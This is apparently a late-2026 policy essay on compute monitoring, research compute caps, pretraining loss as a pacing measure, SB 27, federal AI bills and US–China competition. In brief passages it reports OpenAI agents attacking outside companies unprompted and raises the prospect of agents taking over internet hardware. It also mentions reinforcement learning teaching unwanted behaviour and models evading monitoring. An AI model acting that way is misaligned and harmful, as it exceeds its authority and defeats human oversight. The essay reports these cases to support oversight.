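Lifland argues that nearly every pacing rule short of switching off the chips needs VCAD, because a company could otherwise do the forbidden work on unmonitored compute. To enforce a rule that large training runs need approval, for example, an inspector has to know that no unapproved run is under way in another data centre. The same applies to a rule that developers must monitor their AI agents, since unmonitored agents could be running elsewhere.

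The argument also applies to a deployment lag, a rule that makes a company wait before it uses a new model for its own research. To verify compliance, an auditor has to distinguish internal use from customers' use and identify which model each internal job is running. The auditor also has to check that the company does not get the same research done through a customer's account.

These examples show that most rules need a full inventory of compute and some knowledge of what each part is doing, but not all need the same classification. An auditor enforcing approval for training runs has to recognise large runs but can ignore whether a small experiment counts as safety work. An auditor enforcing a deployment lag has to know whether an experiment uses the new model and whether its purpose is AI research. Only a cap on capabilities research requires dividing all compute into capabilities and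 other work. Lifland concedes that the public disclosures are less essential than the verification, so a government could enforce most of these rules with confidential accounts of compute use.

Lifland also argues for limits on research itself. If a rule only delays training runs, researchers can keep improving their algorithms, creating a stock of unused improvements that Lifland calls a "software overhang". Progress could jump when training resumed, and other developers or foreign spies might obtain the improvements before then. A cap on research compute would slow the discovery of such improvements, because researchers need chips to test new ideas.

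But a compute cap creates an overhang too. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) acknowledges that a company could move its chips back to capabilities research and make a sudden jump. The imaginary company could more than triple its research compute as soon as the rule ended, without buying any chips. A government would have to lift the cap gradually or have another rule ready.

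The safety researcher Evan Hubinger prefers blocking the internal use of new models (a deployment lag) to reallocating compute. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) reply that they rate caps on AI R&D compute as similarly good or slightly better, though they may well change their minds. A cap slows research at once, while a lag has more effect later, when AI does most of the research. They would ideally combine the two, but would support either one alone if it were much easier to introduce.

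Leicht (2026) is more sceptical in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, and thinks limits on compute and other inputs are popular because they are easy to measure and agree to, but that companies could game them fairly easily. Leicht argues that these limits should come first, followed by safety standards a developer must meet before continuing and limits on how much progress it may make at a time. Those later measures would need other measurements, since compute accounts can't show whether a model meets a safety standard or how capable it is.

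### Whether a 15% cap would buy a year

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion" by a year. They use this term for a period of extremely fast progress driven by AI systems that improve AI.

A simple calculation can test whether a year is plausible. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, suggests that having about 3.5 times as much compute might make research about 1.9 times as fast. If speed is proportional to compute raised to some power a, then:

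3.5^a = 1.9, so a ≈ 0.51

Reducing capabilities compute from 66% to 15% of the total would change the speed of research by a factor of:

(15 ÷ 66)^0.51 ≈ 0.47

Research would therefore run at slightly under half speed. Tadepalli's formula for Anthropic gives about the same result, 0.51, if the cap leaves research labour unchanged. METR found that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled since October 2025, so a cap this strict might return the company to about its earlier pace.

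At 0.47 of full speed, 11 months of work takes about 23 months, a delay of one year. Four months of work is delayed by only four or five. The estimated delay therefore depends on how close the explosion is when the cap begins. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the group's median forecasts for an AI that outperforms human AI researchers, which are May 2027 for one member and later that year for the others. A delay of about a year is consistent with a date near the end of 2027, but not with one in May.

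The slowdown could be greater once AI does most of the research, because AI agents also need compute and the company has to count their work on capabilities towards the cap. In Tadepalli's formula, cutting both labour and experiments to 15/66 of their former level cuts the speed to the same fraction, about 23%.

Even that might add little time when it matters most. If a later stage of progress would take one month at full speed, it would take a little over four at 23%. The AI Futures Project similarly argued in August that a fixed cap adds most of its extra time while AI is still relatively weak. It would prefer more time later, when the risks are greater and AI could help more with safety research. A regulator could tighten the cap as models improved, but would then need reliable measurements of their abilities.

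The cap is also a share of a company's total compute, which is growing. A company that increased its compute 4.4-fold could do as much capabilities research under the cap as it did before the cap, though still less than it could have done without one.

An economic model casts doubt on whether cutting capabilities research is the most useful change. Parrack and Tadepalli focus on speed, while oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) and other reports discussed below focus on what models can do. Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) is about how to reduce the chance of catastrophe.

 

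In Gan's model, extra compute for safety research can come from customers or from capabilities research. Taking it from customers does not affect how soon new capabilities arrive. Even so, if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, moving customers' compute to safety early on reduces it to 51%. If the chance is 25%, the same move reduces it to 14%. Both results are within one percentage point of those from the best rule Gan tested that also cut capabilities research.

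These numbers depend on Gan's assumptions about how much safety research achieves and how much service customers can lose. Larsen and Dean's illustration gives most of the freed compute to customers, but if safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, a minimum share for safety could matter more than the cap. A minimum share would also make the definition of safety research more important, because companies would have a reason to label other work as safety research.

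### Pretraining loss as a rival measure

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different yardstick. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after pretraining, the first stage of its training. If the model gives the correct next token a probability p, the loss for that token is −ln(p), and the overall loss is the average over all tokens. A lower loss means better predictions. Researchers also express it as perplexity:

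perplexity = e^loss

According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems when their loss fell to about 0.76. This means the typical probability (geometric mean) that a model gave the correct token rose from 37% to 47%.

Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits based on loss and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a specific milestone. Unlike a compute cap, such a limit would account for better algorithms, which can produce a stronger model from the same chips. For this reason, Tenobrus, a METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), thinks loss is a much better guide than compute alone.

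A faster fall in pretraining loss can also be a warning sign. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed OpenAI's figures for METR and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. At the older rate, the fall from 0.99 to 0.76 would have taken a decade. OpenAI admits that its test used only a small amount of text, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is partly an artefact of the measurement.

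Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's loss curve, but identified three drawbacks of using loss as a limit.

One is that loss misses reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. oaoage reproduces Kaplan's comparison of loss with Anthropic's internal index of overall capability:

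| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so a loss limit would have missed most of the company's progress in that time. A cap on capabilities compute would have covered the reinforcement learning that produced much of that progress.

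Companies could also manipulate the number. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports Kaplan's warning that changes to training could make a model's loss worse without making the model weaker. In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a model that never produces the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on text containing it but could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick, but subtler ones might be hard to distinguish from legitimate changes in method.

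Third, Kaplan worries that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. A model that learns from rewards can learn unwanted behaviour if the tasks or the scoring are flawed. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, and Kaplan cites evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) cites a related point from Anthropic's reply that companies could use the waiting time to find better training methods. Lifland wants a compute cap to prevent this software overhang.

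The companies' losses are not directly comparable either, because each company measures its models on its own private code. Kaplan thinks outsiders can compare only how fast each company's loss curve falls. Larsen and colleagues believe a third party could fairly easily create a shared test. They would support a limit on loss if a competent outsider judged compliance, though they prefer other pacing rules. The Rupture Brief notes that OpenAI named no outside verifier. Kaplan suggested placing evaluators inside companies.

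Kaplan would also track the abilities of fully trained models, how well they evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These measures complement compute accounts, which show how much compute a company puts into capabilities research but not how far its models have advanced. If models improved quickly while reported research compute stayed low, the company might have found a much more efficient method or misreported its compute, and an auditor would have good reason to investigate which.

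### A first attempt at a legal cap

On December 8, 2026, the Californian state senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27. From April 1, 2027, the bill would limit the share of compute that a very large developer could use for frontier research, and make it wait before using a new model for that research. The bill does not yet specify the percentage or the length of the wait. It would cover companies that had spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past year and had trained at least one model with more than 10^25 FLOP. Lifland and colleagues, who advised one of the bill's sponsoring organisations, support it but find serious weaknesses.

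The bill would require developers to publish their compute allocations, but it measures compute in operations and lets each company choose how to count them. A company with several kinds of chips could choose the method that made its research share look smallest. Larsen and Dean's plan would at least require the company to publish the conversion ratios.

Lifland and colleagues are more worried that the cap and the waiting period cover only work with models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. A run of that size takes about 5.6 million GPU-hours, so the imaginary company with one million H100-equivalents could complete one in less than six hours. The company could also do a lot of research with models just below the limit, and better algorithms will make those models more useful. Lifland and colleagues recommend removing or revising the exemption for smaller models.

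The bill also delays independent verification of the compute reports until October 1, 2028, eighteen months after the cap begins, and gives the regulator no power to audit them in the meantime. The group's median forecasts for an AI that outperforms human AI researchers all fall before that date.

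## Competitiveness and the US debate of late 2026

People object to a cap like the one in SB 27, as they do to almost any control on AI, because developers who obey it may lose their lead to rivals who don't. This objection assumes that monitoring takes a developer's money or time or exposes its secrets, that some rivals escape these burdens, that the lost lead matters, and that the loss outweighs the gain in safety. Between July and December 2026, company employees, chief executives and members of Congress argued over whether and how to slow AI development, but few of their proposals mention compute.

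### From an open letter to a White House accord

On July 28, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories on the first day, including Amodei, and Willison (2026) counted 1,324 a few days later. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They wanted these tools to exist in case a slowdown became necessary, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). OpenAI's statement, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, placed that need "at some point in the future".

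By September, Amodei thought it was time to limit the pace of AI progress. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) gives two reasons: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside companies without being told to. The essay proposes that evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the call, according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026).

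In the November sequel, Amodei rejected a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, but outlined a law that would limit how fast AI could improve itself. One limit would require waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could be used to help build the next.

President Trump preferred a voluntary approach. On September 29 he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the accord's four layers of control: checks on models during training and use, an internal team to test those checks, an outside auditor, and a committee of the board. Trump called the accord morally binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Amodei called it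 only "a start". A White House task force has since given developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors.

### Three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three federal proposals that would each create a regulator in the Department of Commerce and let the government block dangerous models.

The FRONTIER Act, which a bipartisan group introduced in July, is the only one of the three with a published compute threshold. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan gives it as 10^26 operations. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years must also publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit. Those with revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion must hire an independent organisation to assess their safeguards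 continuously.

The summary lists no duty to report compute totals, but the spending test is a rough substitute. At $3 per GPU-hour, $1 billion buys about 333 million GPU-hours, enough for nearly six training runs of 10^26 FLOP on H100s running at half their peak speed. Spending also includes experiments and failed runs, which a threshold for a single model does not count. As under the state laws, a well-funded laboratory with no product would be exempt from the fuller duties.

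Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. The bill would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.

The SAFE AI Act is still a draft. Its sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, published an outline in November. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes planned civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models. The later draft would put government evaluators inside companies. It would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, limit either the pace of capability growth or the "inputs" to frontier development. Compute is one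 such input, so CAISI could set a cap like Larsen and Dean's. It would then need accounts of how companies divide their compute.

| Proposal | Role of compute | Who is covered | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter | No measure named | Nobody | None |
| Amodei's essays | None in the main steps or principles | Anthropic, by its own promise | None until a law passes |
| White House accord | None in its reported terms | Six signatory companies | None |
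| FRONTIER Act, July version | Threshold of 10^26 operations | Frontier developers, in tiers by revenue and spending | Up to $1 million a day, or $10 million for defying an emergency order |
| MONITOR Act | No compute report described by Hashim and colleagues | Developers of advanced models | No release without approval |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Possible limits on development inputs | Frontier developers | Civil penalties, blocked releases, liability for harm to others |

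Under the July FRONTIER Act, a violation that lasted a year could bring a fine of $365 million, while California's SB 53 allows at most $1 million for each violation. But according to Hashim and colleagues, the revised bill has no binding federal safety standards. They consider the SAFE draft the strongest of the three, and its delay the biggest problem. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, which would be July 2028 if Congress passed it in January 2027.

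Two narrower proposals would measure AI's role in AI research. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, which the Office of Rep. George Whitesides describes as a direct response to the open letter, would have CAISI track how well AI systems develop their successors. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, reports that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation has proposed a similar plan for company disclosures.

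None of this was close to becoming law in the autumn. In mid-September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that no AI bill approved by a committee over the summer had reached the House floor.

### What monitoring costs a developer

The paperwork is cheap. In 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that it would take each company about 330 hours a year. At $200 an hour, that is $66,000, or 0.04% of the $170 million cost of a training run of 10^26 FLOP. An audit of every GPU-hour would cost more. Evaluators are also affordable: ten of them, each paid $400,000 a year (roughly what Anthropic offers some entry-level staff), would cost $4 million a year, while Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion.

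Technical checks can be more expensive. The cheaper of the two recent methods of recording training would add as much as $32 million to the cost of that run. A company's trade secrets could also leak, although the risk is lower if the auditor reports only broad shares of compute.

Monitoring makes it possible to enforce limits on research, and those limits would slow US developers more than the monitoring itself. A 15% cap on capabilities research might halve the speed of progress, while a quarterly report of the same figures would hardly affect it. Opponents and supporters often discuss monitoring and limits together, which makes monitoring seem more harmful to competitiveness than it is.

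Having no settled rules also has disadvantages. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* argues that unpredictable government decisions slow innovation. It cites the administration's export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5. The administration treated OpenAI's GPT-5.5 very differently, although the two models had similar capabilities, and later lifted the restrictions on Fable 5 without explaining why. A developer could plan more easily around a published threshold than around such decisions.

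### Rivals who escape the rules

Within one country, a law can give every large developer the same duties, so complying doesn't put any of them at a disadvantage to the others. A voluntary scheme can't do this because it doesn't bind developers that stay out. Amazon, for example, trains its own models but did not sign the White House accord.

One gap in SB 27 is that a start-up could use a large developer's newest model for AI research without waiting and without adding to the developer's compute total. Lifland and colleagues worry that the results would reach the developer, which could then buy the research it was not allowed to do.

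Foreign rivals are the harder problem, and Chinese developers are close behind American ones. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best model with downloadable weights, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The calculation uses benchmark scores and compares only public models. American developers have stronger models they have not released, so the true gap may be larger.

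If a 60-day wait delayed every American developer by 60 days and no Chinese one, the three-month American lead would shrink to about a month. A 90-day delay would almost eliminate it. A one-year delay, which Larsen and Dean hope their cap would cause, would put the Chinese developer about nine months ahead.

These figures assume that Chinese progress would continue at the same speed, which is doubtful if Chinese companies learn from American models. They can do this through distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. American politicians and Anthropic regard foreign distillation as a serious problem. The more it contributes to Chinese progress, the more a slowdown in America would slow China too. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of that contribution, so the three-month gap remains good evidence against a strict American cap that no other country adopts.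 The gap is poor evidence against monitoring, because the paperwork would not delay a company by three months.

### How much a lead is worth

A lead over another American company matters greatly to investors but much less to national security. If Anthropic slows down and OpenAI overtakes it, the leading models are still American. The competitiveness objection is therefore strongest when it concerns China. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* says the federal government has opposed state rules on frontier AI for fear that overregulation would discourage development.

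Amodei also thinks the lead over China matters. The November essay says that democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, and Anthropic has warned that such states might build stronger models than American ones. But a lead also allows a country to slow down safely. A government with a year's lead could use six months of it for safety research and stay ahead, while a three-month lead would leave little time for that.

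The final premise compares this loss with the safety gained. Amodei argues that an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, because researchers can now study dangerous behaviour in real systems. The September essay estimates that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents like OpenAI's might be able to take over much of the internet's hardware. These are one chief executive's judgements, though they conflict with his company's commercial interest in going faster.

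Suppose a year's delay lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe by 5 percentage points and raises the chance that an authoritarian state takes the lead by 10. The delay is then worthwhile only if the catastrophe would be more than twice as bad as losing the lead. If the percentages were reversed, the catastrophe would need to be only more than half as bad. Nobody knows either percentage, so the premise that delay does more harm than good is no better established than its opposite.

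Some safety measures don't require a company to give up its technical lead. In Gan's economic model, for example, a company can move compute from customers to safety research. It would lose revenue, which a foreign rival could still exploit, but not its lead. A mutual limit could also preserve a lead if both sides slowed down equally. Amodei relies on this when he claims that coordinated pacing would sacrifice neither commercial advantage nor the American lead.

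### Two companies that can't see each other's compute

Suppose companies A and B each have the equivalent of one million H100s. Each would accept a 15% cap on capabilities research if the other did, but neither can see how the other uses its chips. The table scores each outcome for A and then for B, with higher numbers better:

| | B keeps the cap | B breaks the cap |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the cap | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
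| A breaks the cap | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B keeps the cap, A does better to keep it too, since 4 is more than 3. If B breaks it, A does better to break it as well. A's choice therefore depends on p, the chance it gives to B's keeping the cap:

A's expected score for keeping the cap = 4p + 0 × (1 − p)

A's expected score for breaking it = 3p + 2 × (1 − p)

Keeping the cap is better only if p is above two thirds. If A thinks p is one half, it breaks the cap. B reasons the same way, and both get 2 when they could have had 4.

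Now suppose an auditor examines both companies' chips and has a 90% chance of catching a breach early. If one company is caught, the other also drops the cap, and both score 2. A company that keeps the cap while the other cheats now has an expected score of 1.8 instead of 0, and a company that cheats while the other complies has an expected score of 2.1 instead of 3. A should keep the cap if p is above about 10%, so it needs far less trust in B than before.

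Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a less hopeful situation. In a prisoner's dilemma, each company's favourite outcome is to race while the other holds back, so the 3s in the table become 5s. Without monitoring, A breaks the cap whatever it believes about B. With the same auditor, cheating on a compliant partner has an expected score of only 2.3, and A should again keep the cap if p is above roughly 10%. If the auditor catches only half of all breaches in time, A should keep the cap only if it is at least two-thirds confident that B will too.

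Quick detection matters because the scores apply only if the honest company can react before the cheat has gained much. The fortnightly reports that Larsen and Dean propose might be frequent enough. A yearly audit, like those in the Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act, would often come too late. A large fine could replace the threat to retaliate, and it would not end the agreement.

Monitoring doesn't settle what the limit should be. If company A had two million chips and company B had one million, a 15% cap on capabilities research would allow A to use 300,000 chips and B 150,000. B might refuse to make that disadvantage permanent. B could also exceed the cap by less than the auditor's margin of error, or discover a better training method and pull ahead within the cap. If a third company accepted neither the cap nor the audit, it would gain on both A and B.

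### Antitrust limits on agreements

A and B would take a legal risk if they made this bargain themselves. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and two competitors who agree to improve their products more slowly could face a case under it, whatever their motive. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. Agreeing on how to test a model is probably safer than agreeing on how fast to improve it, so the regular meetings on safety standards promised in the White House accord should carry less risk.

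The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, a bill from July, would let AI companies share information about security threats, including foreign distillation, and coordinate their responses (Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, 2026). It includes protections against anti-competitive behaviour. Sharing a warning about an attack is much narrower than agreeing on a research cap, so the bill would not obviously protect A and B.

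Congress or a state could solve most of the problem by setting the cap itself. Each company would then obey the law without any agreement with the others. An auditor could tell the regulator whether each company had complied, so that no company saw another's figures.

### The charge that incumbents gain

If governments set the limits, the largest companies will try to influence them. According to *AI leaders beg*, Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", which means that an industry shapes its rules for its own benefit. Sacks had already objected that Anthropic's draft bill would cover too many start-ups.

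In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) is equally suspicious of Amodei but draws the opposite conclusion about regulation. Karpf thinks Amodei's concern is genuine, yet finds that each proposal would help Anthropic, which was leading the race and preparing to sell shares. Karpf sees the embedded evaluators as the main weakness. They would depend on the AI industry for their income if it paid them well, but would eventually apply for jobs there if they earned a fifth of what the staff beside them earn. Bank supervisors also work inside banks, but they are backed by government power.

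Anthropic's leaked bill gave the charge some support. Hashim judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it read as if the company had put its business interests ahead of safety.

A spending test like the one in the FRONTIER Act addresses part of Sacks's objection, because it exempts a young company that has spent less than $1 billion from the most expensive duties. A cap limited to large developers could even help smaller rivals catch up. Among the companies subject to the cap, however, applying the same percentage to each favours whichever already has the most chips, as in the example of A and B.

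Karpf's objection calls for a different remedy. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and many other organisations asked the Senate to let the government, rather than AI companies, set binding safety standards, and to make independent audits compulsory. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) wanted the law to require independent monitors at every company. The SAFE draft goes furthest, since its evaluators would work for the government. Officials can also leave for better-paid jobs in industry, but a developer could not dismiss them or decide what they publish. An idea can benefit Anthropic and still be right, so the better test is whether the company would control its evaluators.

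### Prospects for China's participation

The example of A and B also applies to two countries, except that no government can impose a cap or a fine on them. Each would have to rely on its own response if the other cheated, and would need reliable proof of cheating early enough to act.

During a Chinese state visit in September, the White House announced steps towards a hotline between the United States and China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline doesn't require either country to count its chips or admit inspectors. Amodei wants to pursue further agreement with China while keeping American export controls on chips, and says such agreements have to take the difficulty of verification seriously.

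These two aims partly conflict. Export controls give Chinese buyers a reason to hide the chips they obtain, which makes a register less reliable. In early December, members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about Nvidia chips diverted to China through a company called Megaspeed. Huang said he had not known about the diversion, according to Hashim and colleagues.

By Epoch AI's count, China has about 6% of the world's leading AI chips. If it also had all the chips attributed to smaller companies and unknown owners, its share would be 22%. Even then, the same percentage cap for every country would allow China much less research compute than the United States, so Chinese officials would probably want something in return, such as access to more chips.

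A Chinese developer only three months behind might refuse any limit because it thinks it could soon take the lead. It might also fear the same accidents that persuaded Amodei to slow down. Monitoring can't make the US or Chinese government want an agreement. If both wanted one, inspections of declared data centres could begin with existing technology, but neither side could yet rule out that the other had a hidden cluster.
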